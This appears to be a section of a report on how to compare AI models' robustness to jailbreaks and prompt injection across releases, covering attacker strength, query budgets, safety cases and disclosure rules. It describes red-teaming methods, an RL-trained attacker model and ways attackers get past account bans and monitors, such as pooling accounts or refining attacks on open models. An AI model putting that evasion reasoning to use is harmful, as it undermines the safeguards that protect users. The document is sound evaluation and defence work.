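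In the last row, the success rate with thinking rose from 10.0% on Opus 4.5 to 32.5% on Opus 5. Both cards name Shade as the attacker and allow 200 attempts, and both tests seem to have had 40 scenarios, but Opus 5 faced a later version of Shade. Anthropic explains in the 2026 cards that Shade had trained on an earlier set of models before attacking the new ones, and that set included Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than Opus 4.5. The rise could reflect a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both, and only a new test of Opus 4.5 with the current version of Shade could separate the two effects.

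The same caution applies to the tracker and the Opus 5 card, although both report Gray Swan tests at 15 attempts. The card's 2.0% for Opus 5 would put it ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, yet press accounts place the Claude models behind Google's. Either the tracker uses different attacks or settings, or it doesn't include Opus 5, or the score varies between runs by more than the gap. Until Gray Swan or Anthropic publishes results for both models from one run, readers can't tell from these figures which model is harder to hijack.

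## Whether elicitation effort can be compared across model releases

Shade made 200 attempts per scenario against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, but the attacker changed between the two tests, so the effort was not equal. Elicitation effort is everything an attacker or tester puts into making a model fail, and the number of attempts is only one part of it. To compare two releases fairly, a tester has to match the other parts too, or estimate how much the differences affect the results.

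### The parts of elicitation effort

| Part | What a tester can count | What a tester can only describe |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Responses from the target | How much the queries differed from one another |
| Attacker computation | Tokens, operations or money, in training and in use | Whether the training suited this target |
| Attacker model | Version and benchmark scores | Skill at attacking |
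| Expert hours | Hours worked and number of people | Skill, experience and ideas from earlier work |
| Tools | Which programs the attacker had and how often it used them | How much they helped |
| Access | Rate limits and number of accounts | What the attacker could see and change |
| Knowledge of the defence | Very little | How the defence works and which attacks already beat it |

A limit on queries leaves the other six parts free to vary. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Two of the paper's experiments show that the other parts can change an attacker's success rate even when the number of queries is the same. In the first, an attacker model succeeded on more problems when it had a tool that let it read the target's replies before trying again than when it made independent attempts. In the second, GPT-Red's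 training led it to succeed more often than GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI had built it from.

The attacker's access to information also matters. GPT-Red could usually see the user's latest message, often the probabilities the target gave to each token, and sometimes a full record of what the target did after reading the attack. An ordinary outsider sees none of these. The attacks on MELON showed that knowledge of the defence also helps attackers.

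A comparison of attackers is hard to interpret when several parts of it differ at once. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its GPT-Red model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red's rate is for final attacks, submitted after it had tested drafts on the target. The human rate is probably the average for single attacks, because participants in the original competition beat even the most robust model in more than 13% of scenarios.

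The different parts of elicitation effort can't be converted into one another. Money comes closest to a common unit, but it fails when an attacker uses a published jailbreak that took someone else months to develop and is now free.

### What "it scored lower" assumes

A developer who argues that a new release scored lower than the old one, and is therefore more robust, relies on four premises:

1. Both models faced the same goals and the same judge.
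2. Both attackers had the same number of attempts, and an attempt meant the same thing in both tests.
3. The attackers were equally strong.
4. Neither model had trained on the attacks in the test.

Readers can check the goals and attempts if the developer states them. The strength of the attackers is harder to check and define. Using the same attacker on both models doesn't guarantee equal strength, because that attacker may know one model much better than the other. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new version resisted existing attacks much better than an attack developed specifically for it. Anyone who had used only the existing attacks would have overstated how much the new version had improved. A better standard is for testers to put the same effort into adapting attacks to each model.

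Training a model on known attacks is sensible because it protects users from them. But it lowers their success rate without necessarily making the model more robust to other attacks, so that rate no longer measures general robustness.

A stronger attacker in the second test hides an improvement in robustness, while training the model on the test attacks exaggerates it. Both errors can occur in the same comparison and offset each other, so a modest, believable change in the score is no evidence that the comparison's premises hold.

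### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer tests two releases on the same goals with the same number of attempts, but improves its attacker in between.

| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | not measured | 20% |

If the developer publishes each model's score at release, readers see 20% and then 20%, which looks like no progress. But the new attacker succeeds on 50% of goals against the old model and only 20% against the new one, so the new model is far more robust to this attacker. The published change is the sum of two changes that cancel:

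(20 − 50) + (50 − 20) = −30 + 30 = 0

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of changing the attacker.

The empty cell, the percentage of goals on which the old attacker succeeds against the new model, also matters. If it were 5%, the improvement would be 15 points against old attacks and 30 against new ones, so no single figure would describe how much the model had improved. If it were 30%, the new model would be worse than its predecessor against old attacks, perhaps because training on new ones had weakened an earlier protection. Real attackers can use both kinds, so a developer who fills in only the right-hand column could miss this regression.

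Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 have the same problem, since neither of the other two cells is public.

### GPT-Red, an attacker that improves between releases

OpenAI deliberately changes its attackers with each release. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) already described automated red teaming based on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that each production model since GPT-5.2 has been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, although OpenAI dates the practice from GPT-5.3.

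GPT-Red learned by playing against a varied group of target models, in rounds that worked roughly as follows:

1. The training system chooses a task, a target and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the target and reads the results.
3. It submits one final attack, and automated checks reject anything a real attacker could not have done.
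4. The target reads the attack and continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack worked. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Training adjusts both models towards the behaviour that earned rewards.

In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the targets learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. A low success rate just after a model has trained against an attacker may therefore be temporary.

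OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different rates.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in a copy of the public competition's scenarios | below 4% |
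| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out indirect injections, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |

The last figure leaves out one apparent success that people checked and rejected. Wallace and colleagues warn that grading errors and ambiguous cases affect all their tests, so some of the failures in the fourth row may not be real.

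The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. It is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this attacker in unfamiliar settings rather than just memorising particular texts. But GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, so the figure doesn't measure how the model would do against an attacker that had. It is also a rate per attempt, not per goal. After 1,000 independent attempts in each environment, the share of environments in which GPT-Red succeeded at least once could be as low as 0.05%, if it always succeeds in the same few and never in the rest, or as high as 39%, if all are equally hard.

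OpenAI also reports that its new model fails one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model did four months earlier. The announcement doesn't name the earlier model or give either failure rate, and a fall from 60% to 10% would matter far more to users than one from 0.6% to 0.1%. Ratios between success rates also usually shrink over repeated attempts, so this one probably would too. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks in the preprint consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated. If the hardest is one of them, the new model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, while the old one had trained, at most, on attacks from its predecessors.

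In the preprint's more useful comparison, Wallace and colleagues ran the same GPT-Red, with the same access, against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. The success rate fell with every release. This corresponds to the new-attacker column of the two-by-two table and supports the claim that the models improved. The size of the improvement is less certain because the newest model, GPT-5.6, had two advantages. It was trained against GPT-Red, and GPT-Red was trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

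On the IPI benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts. This suggests that resistance to GPT-Red carries over only partly to attacks from other sources. It doesn't refute OpenAI's results, because the benchmark used stored attacks and the models may have had extra safeguards.

### The gap in capability between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker model while capping queries at 25 per goal. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because a model that refuses to write attacks would look like a weak attacker. They then tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, a method that rewrites requests persuasively. Each pair's score was the highest success rate any of the four methods achieved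 on 50 HarmBench goals.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The median curve across targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). When attacker and target have the same score, the bracket is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. The next table applies it to an old model and an old attacker that both score 50% on MMLU-Pro, and to a new pair that both score 60%.

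| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 31% | 48% |
| New model | 18% | 31% |

A developer who always attacked its newest model with an equally capable one would publish the same attack success rate, 31%, every time. Each model would be harder to break than the last, but the attacking model would also be more capable.

The formula is too crude to correct published scores. With only 50 goals, a single success rate can have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Three Llama 2 models and the smallest model in the first Llama 3 release were far more robust than their capability predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that training a model specifically to attack could make it a much stronger attacker than its MMLU-Pro score suggests. GPT-Red, which beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, is an example.

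Capability does not always predict a target's robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a red teamer at the UK AI Security Institute, showed data from a human red-teaming competition in which scores on GPQA, a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributes most of the recent progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. This is compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' result because their targets ranged from very weak to very strong models and mostly had no special safeguards, so capability could explain more of the variation.

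### The same attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) came closer to equal effort by using the same attacker model against two Anthropic models. The June 2026 test covered 7,826 harmful goals and four families of attack. One family, h4rm3l, applies six fixed disguises to each request. A response counted as a jailbreak if at least two of three judge models rated it harmful.

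| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| PAIR | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| PAP | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| h4rm3l | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The PAIR rates aren't directly comparable, because the PAIR runs covered 38 of the 55 types of harm for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5. The other three attacks used the same goals and settings on both models, and the 424-goal gap under TAP can't be due to chance.

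The judging was weaker than it appears because one of the three judges approved 99% to 100% of the responses it saw, so one more vote was enough. Franco later had five judges mark the stored responses and required four votes, which lowered the TAP rates to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5 but didn't change their order.

Franco also found that Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from declining to engage. That explanation is plausible, but the advantage is still real, since an attacker who gets no reply has failed. The two models also replied on different sets of goals, so their success rates among replies aren't directly comparable.

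A later revision added Fable 5.1. Under the stricter judging, the success rate rose from 5.0% on Fable 5 to 8.8% on Fable 5.1 with TAP, and from 0.4% to 7.6% with PAP. These rates are hard to compare because Franco attacked Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B and Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

Franco gives three reasons for thinking that the new attacker doesn't explain everything. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker shouldn't make any category safer, yet attack success on child-safety goals under TAP fell by almost half. A stronger attacker should also help all attacks about equally, but success rose much more with PAP. The last argument is doubtful. PAP depends on writing one persuasive request without feedback, while TAP can repair a poor first draft, so a better writer could easily help PAP more. The fall on child-safety goals is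 better evidence that the model itself changed, though it shows robustness improving on those goals while it declined overall. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would supply the missing result, but Franco hasn't done this.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Time spent by skilled people includes work that query counts miss, such as thinking of a new approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the best-known figure, a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute measured this for biological misuse. Davies put the times at about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

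Time is, as he said, "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes exclude the work of finding that attack, which exaggerates the increase. But Davies also said that the institute's attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve. If the team was more skilled by the time it tested the second model, the seven hours understate how long the earlier team would have needed. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear whether the factor of 40 is too high or too low.

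Chance adds more uncertainty. If the institute ran one search per model and each search was equally likely to succeed at any moment, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average times would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Expert work isn't that random, but one search per model still can't establish a precise ratio.

The two models may also have come from different developers. Davies said that the newest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours, a tenfold range at the same point in time. The institute states that the report isn't meant to compare specific models. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless describes the rise as a roughly 40-fold improvement between "model generations", which suggests a more direct succession from one model to the next than the report claims.

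The time needed to jailbreak even a single model depends heavily on the goal. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The 40-fold figure is therefore evidence that targeted safeguards can make an expert's work much harder, but it is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour.

Experts can also do more in an hour as tools improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with that tool can do more in seven hours than the 2025 team could, so a future model that also takes seven hours to jailbreak would probably be more robust than the one Davies described.

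### Designs for comparison over time

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze an attacker | The new model against old attacks | One run per release | Developers learn to beat it |
| Rerun new attackers on old models | Old models against new attacks | One run per old model | The attacker may know the old models better |
| Keep reference models | How much the attacker has improved | Keeping the models available | The improvement may differ between models |
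| Hold back attacks | Resistance to attacks outside training | Fewer attacks to train on | Attacks from one source resemble one another |
| Fix expert hours | How often experts succeed within a time limit | Many hours of skilled work | Skill varies and grows |

Testing each release with the same frozen attacker takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the attacker eventually becomes too weak to measure improvement. Human attacks from the 2025 competition no longer succeed against GPT-5.6, so they can't show whether its successor is more robust. They could still reveal a regression, so they are worth rerunning.

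Rerunning new attackers on old models gives the comparison that published scores usually lack. Wallace and colleagues did this on a small scale. They saved copies of an attacker and a target at several stages of training, then tested the attackers against earlier and later targets. Later attackers did better against almost all the targets, which suggests that they had become more skilled in general. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did better against the model it had practised on and worse against others. A developer who reruns such a specialised attacker on an older model could therefore mistake the attacker's unfamiliarity with that model for robustness.

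The computation limit for these runs also needs care. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit for AI agents changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier capability appeared to improve. The same could happen with automated attackers. If newer attackers make better use of long searches, a small fixed limit will hide much of their improvement.

Testing the old and new attackers on the same reference model measures how much the attacker has improved. Suppose the old attacker succeeds on 20% of goals against the reference model and the new attacker on 50%. The odds of success have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the new attacker succeeds on 20% of goals against the latest release, dividing those odds by four gives 1:16, so the old attacker would be expected to succeed on about 6%. This assumes that the attacker improved equally against both models. The assumption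 fails if one of them was trained on the new attacker's attacks, as GPT-5.6 was with GPT-Red. Using several reference models would at least show how much the improvement varies.

Holding back attacks controls for what a model was trained on, not for how strong the attacker is. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each domain out of training, along with the whole domain of agentic coding. The excluded domain is a harder test than the split by strength, because attacks in the two halves can share a style even when they share no text. An outside tester can go further by using attacks from a source the developer has never seen. Each held-back attack is useful only until the developer trains on it.

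To compare expert hours, the tester can randomly assign half the experts to start with the old model and half with the new one, so that ideas carried over from one model to the other affect both equally. Every expert gets the same time limit, and the tester reports how many succeeded and when. With ten separate successful searches per model and the same average times as in the UK institute's two tests, the interval for the ratio would narrow from 1.1–1,600 to about 17–103. The ten searches on the second model alone would take 70 hours of expert time, at seven hours each.

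### When old models or benchmarks disappear

If a developer withdraws an old model, outside testers can no longer run new attackers on it, and its cell in the new-attacker column stays empty. The developer can still run the test if it has kept the model, but everyone else has to estimate the result from reference models. Open models are the safest references because anyone with a copy can keep running them, whereas a hosted model can change or disappear. But open models often lack the safeguards that surround commercial ones, so an attacker's improvement against them may poorly predict its improvement against a protected system.

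Stored responses solve part of the problem. Franco could apply stricter judging to the June results because the original responses were still on file. A tester who had kept only the verdicts would have had to attack both models again. But stored responses can't show how an old model would have responded to attacks written later.

Replacing a benchmark also makes scores hard to compare across releases, because the old and new benchmarks use different goals and attacks. OpenAI writes that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and Anthropic replaced ART with IPI for the same reason. A tester can link two benchmarks by running both on several models with the same budget, provided the models' scores differ on both. If every current model scores zero on the old benchmark, its scores can't be converted to the new scale, because two models that both score zero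 might score 2% and 20% on the new one. The tester would then need older, weaker models, which their developers may have withdrawn.

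## Query budgets in safety cases and disclosure rules

A developer can show that a new release is harder to break than the last one and still not know whether it is safe enough to deploy. For that, a safety case has to connect the attack success rate in a test to what attackers could do with the deployed model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of misuse safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

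1. Real attackers can spend at most q queries on a goal before the developer stops them.
2. Testers who had at least q queries per goal rarely succeeded.
3. The testers were at least as able as the real attackers.
4. The harm from the remaining successes is tolerable.

If attackers can spend 500 queries and the testers had only 100, the second premise fails however low the measured success rate was.

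### Objections to each premise

The first premise is weak because developers ban accounts, and an attacker who loses one can open another, borrow one or share the work with friends. A ban rule also usually counts only the queries that a monitor flags, so queries that the monitor misses don't bring the attacker closer to a ban. The developer can reply that identity checks make each new account slow to obtain, and that it can measure the delay, but few evaluations include this. Access controls and monitoring after release determine q, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole system, including these controls and monitoring.

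A critic can challenge the second premise by saying that the testers attacked a different system from the one now in use. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A low attack success rate measured in June may not hold in October. The developer's best reply is to keep testing after release. The developer could also argue that every change since the test has strengthened the safeguards, but would need separate evidence for that.

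The third premise is uncertain because the testers' skill is hard to measure, and the best of several thousand attackers may be better than anyone the developer hired. Developers usually respond by limiting the claim to novices, whom a professional red team should easily outperform. That works only until an expert publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy, so the developer also needs a way to find and fix published jailbreaks quickly.

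The objection to the fourth premise is that a success rate doesn't account for the number of attackers or the damage each could do. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for scam emails but not for help with a pathogen. In the developer's favour, NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that harms to public safety often require a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. The developer can estimate the missing quantities, but the estimates will depend mostly on expert judgement.

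### An account ban after 20 flagged queries

Suppose a developer bans an account after 20 flagged queries, and its red team made 100 queries per goal. The red team reached 3% of the goals within 20 queries and 10% within 100. The developer might argue that it tested five times as many queries as any attacker will get.

That is true of an attacker with one account. Five people who pool their accounts, or one person with five accounts, can send 100 flagged queries toward the same goal, which is the largest number tested. The table gives the success rate for larger numbers of accounts, assuming that the monitor flags every query and that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. The ranges cover every mix of easy and hard goals consistent with the two measured rates.

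| Accounts used on one goal | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3% (measured) |
| 5 | 100 | 10% (measured) |
| 10 | 200 | 13% to 18% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 15% to 61% |

Five accounts is also the most the test can cover. If the monitor flags only half of the attack queries, an account lasts 40 queries on average, so 100 queries cover two and a half accounts. If it flags one in five, an account lasts about 100 queries, and the test has no margin. So the developer has to report both the number of queries the red team made and the fraction the monitor flagged.

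On the other hand, the ban depends on an account's total flagged queries across all goals, while the red team had 100 for each goal. An attacker with one account who wanted ten different answers could use an average of only two flagged queries on each. To match the red team's budget on all ten goals, the attacker would need 50 accounts. The test's query budget is therefore much more generous to the attacker for harms that require many answers than for harms that require only one.

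An attacker can also prepare on other models. An attacker who downloads an open model can't be banned from using it, so they can refine an attack there for weeks and use the 20 flagged queries only for finished texts. If each finished text has a 10% chance of working, 20 of them have an 88% chance of at least one success, far above the 3% that the red team achieved starting from scratch. The replayed attacks from the public prompt-injection competition showed that such transfers are realistic. To cover this attacker, testers have to give the red team time on other models first and report that time separately from the queries to the target.

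Many attackers working independently create a different problem. If 1,000 people each use one account and each has a 3% chance of success, about 30 will succeed. If the harm is so serious that one success is too many, each attacker's chance would have to be about 0.005% to keep the chance of any success below 5%. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, the red team would need about 58,000 separate runs of 20 queries without a success, or nearly 1.2 million queries. No human red team could run that many, so the developer would have to show instead that a successful answer rarely leads to harm, or that it can detect and repair a failure before much harm follows.

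### Turning red-team time into added risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the whole argument for a hypothetical developer. They measure effort in time instead of queries. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They call this a "misuse attempt", a much larger unit than an attempt in ASR@k.

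The developer first measures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the attacker would need to know.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording.
3. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards).
4. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards.
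5. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

The developer tests bans separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a replacement account takes two days, an attacker who uses up five accounts in the earlier example loses eight days on the four replacements. Treating a ban as a delay is more realistic than assuming that a banned attacker gives up.

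The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI assistant adds. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of projects per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that a project lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a misprint, because the added risk could then never be positive.)

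The red team's results enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the success curves without and with safeguards, Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time in days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker makes r requests in r/Q days without safeguards, and reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later with them.

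An invented example shows how much depends on E(r). Suppose there are 20 projects a year, each lasting 90 days, and an attacker facing no safeguards makes two requests a day. A project has a 0.1% chance of success without an assistant. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is 0.4% after 30 days of work, 0.8% after 45, 1.7% after 80 and 2% after 90.

| Time lost to safeguards | Requests fulfilled in 90 days | Chance of success | Added successes per year |
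|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 2% | 0.38 |
| One day per request | 60 | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| Half a day per request | 90 | 0.8% | 0.14 |
| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak, then none | 160 | 1.7% | 0.32 |

If the red team overestimates the delay by a factor of two, the developer underestimates the added risk by more than half. The problem is worse in the last row, where the safeguards impose a ten-day delay but remove only about a sixth of the added risk. A red team that stopped after nine days would report no successes. Clymer and colleagues' curves can show whether an attacker must spend the effort once or on every request, provided the test runs long enough, but a single success rate at a fixed budget can't.

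If the safeguards slow the attacker enough, p_post falls below the chance of success with no assistant, and the equation wrongly implies that releasing the assistant reduces risk. In practice, the attacker would stop using the assistant, so a developer should never let p_post fall below the no-assistant curve in the calculation.

Clymer and colleagues treat the estimate as provisional. In their proposal, the developer keeps the red team working after release, lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and fixes or restricts the model within a month if the forecast risk approaches the limit. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. They call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

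The paper acknowledges that its uplift model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs and that some of the model's assumptions are false, although it argues that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The method also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests. Overly cautious evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies for no benefit.

Time is also an imperfect unit, because a person might need a day to send 100 queries that a script sends in a minute. If the red team works by hand and attackers automate, the measured delay will be longer than the delay attackers face. A safety case therefore needs query counts as well as hours.

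### Do developers' own safety arguments state a budget?

Published arguments by real developers are less complete. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post about safeguards against biological misuse, says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence of robustness, but that neither has published a full, valid safety case. This is one writer's judgement, but it fits the documents.

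Anthropic is the best test because it has published the most. Its evidence includes a 2025 paper on the classifiers that screen requests and responses, which Clymer and colleagues cite as an example of large-scale red teaming. The budget in the paper's title, "thousands of hours of red teaming", is a total over all participants. A total of 3,000 hours, for example, could mean ten people working 300 hours each or 300 people working ten hours each. The first would be much stronger evidence about an attacker who persists for months.

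Hours of red teaming also can't be converted into queries per goal. In the grading scheme that Clymer and colleagues prefer, which they say resembles an Anthropic bug bounty, red teamers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. This allows 12 submissions an hour, with any number of queries between them. The budget in hours is therefore evidence that skilled people tried hard, but it doesn't establish that they made at least as many queries as a real attacker could before a ban.

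Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives budgets for its prompt-injection tests. Those tests measure whether a third party can hijack an agent, so they can't support the card's conclusion that little risk remains from users who want help with chemical or biological weapons.

### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these providers must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market.

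The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* contains voluntary recommendations and a template for developers to fill in. NIST's misuse guideline is also voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a second public draft. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025), researchers propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria for system cards and similar reports.

| Document | Relevant wording | Would it reveal k? |
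|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as summarised by BCLP | "details of systemic risk identification, analysis and mitigations" | Not necessarily, and the report goes to a regulator |
| UK AI Security Institute | "gather and document evidence about the effectiveness of their safeguards" | Not necessarily |
| NIST, on red teaming | "resources, level of access, and time available to the red team" | Hours yes, queries only if they count as resources |
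| NIST, on capability tests | "in enough detail to reproduce it" | Yes, but for a different kind of test |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | "28 specific criteria for ChemBio evaluations" | No, since it covers capabilities |

Signatories also "recognise the importance of continuously assessing" how effective their mitigations are, according to the EU Code's opening principles. A developer could do that and describe the results in detail without disclosing the number of attempts, k. But the regulator can ask for it. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and access to models, apply from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore obtain k without it being made public.

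The UK institute recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them. The query budget q belongs among these assumptions. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. But it suggests publishing only "potentially redacted versions" of the final justification, so a developer could redact the query budget.

NIST's draft comes closest to giving readers what they need. In it, NIST tells developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker, and to make up any shortfall with extra access or an easier task. Developers must also describe a capability test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, which requires stating k. Oddly, for red teaming, where k matters more, NIST asks only for a description of the exercise and a high-level summary of the results. A developer could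 comply without disclosing k, for example by writing that five experts with full access worked for two weeks.

STREAM's criteria are for tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to three model reports from spring 2025. A developer can report such a test perfectly without disclosing how long its safeguards withstood an attack. The checklist format would also suit attack budgets well because it makes a missing number easy to notice.

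Newer guidance doesn't fill the gap. In January 2025, NIST advised evaluators that repeated attempts may give more realistic results, but this advice covered how to test, not what to publish. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks. The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red teaming of safeguards, even when automated.

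GovAI recommends that developers use a standard form to report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards, for each major way they offer a model. Separate reporting matters for query budgets because one product may ban accounts while another with the same model doesn't. To reveal k, the form would need to include the definition of an attempt, the maximum number of queries per goal, the number of goals, and the successes at several smaller budgets.

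### The case against publishing budgets

The main security argument against disclosure is that detailed results help attackers. If a developer reports that success rises from 3% at 20 queries to 10% at 100, an attacker learns that further attempts are worthwhile and roughly how many accounts to buy. NIST accepts part of this argument and, in its draft, calls for developers to share as much detail about safeguards as they can "without rendering the safeguards ineffective".

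The number of queries that testers had, k, can usually be disclosed, though there is good reason to keep some other numbers secret. The ban threshold is more sensitive than k, because an attacker who knows that the limit is 20 can stop at 19 and switch accounts. The successful prompts are more sensitive still. Disclosing k reveals neither the threshold nor the prompts. Attackers already know that trying again helps, and an attack success curve that stays low up to 1,000 queries might even discourage them.

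A second worry is that developers will tune their safeguards to whatever budget they have to publish. If everyone reports ASR@100, protection that matters only after the hundredth query won't improve a developer's score. The developer could also focus on goals that attackers usually reach between the 50th and 100th queries and neglect harder ones. Publishing the whole success-budget curve removes the incentive to improve one point on it, but developers could still neglect protection beyond the largest budget it covers. An outside tester can counter this by running some tests with a larger budget that the developer doesn't know in advance.

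Disclosure can also make the developers who test hardest look worse. A company that gives its red team 1,000 queries will publish a higher attack success rate than a rival that allows ten, and headlines rarely mention the difference. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic had the highest prompt-injection rate and had also disclosed the most. This is a reason to publish k, the number of queries, beside every rate, so that readers can tell when a higher rate reflects more thorough testing.

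Developers could instead disclose the details only to auditors or governments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. NIST's draft allows for sharing sensitive details only with national security authorities. An auditor can see the prompts, the ban threshold and the full log, and check whether the testers' budget exceeded q. Some evaluators also publish their own findings. SecureBio, which tests models before release, says it has issued public reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

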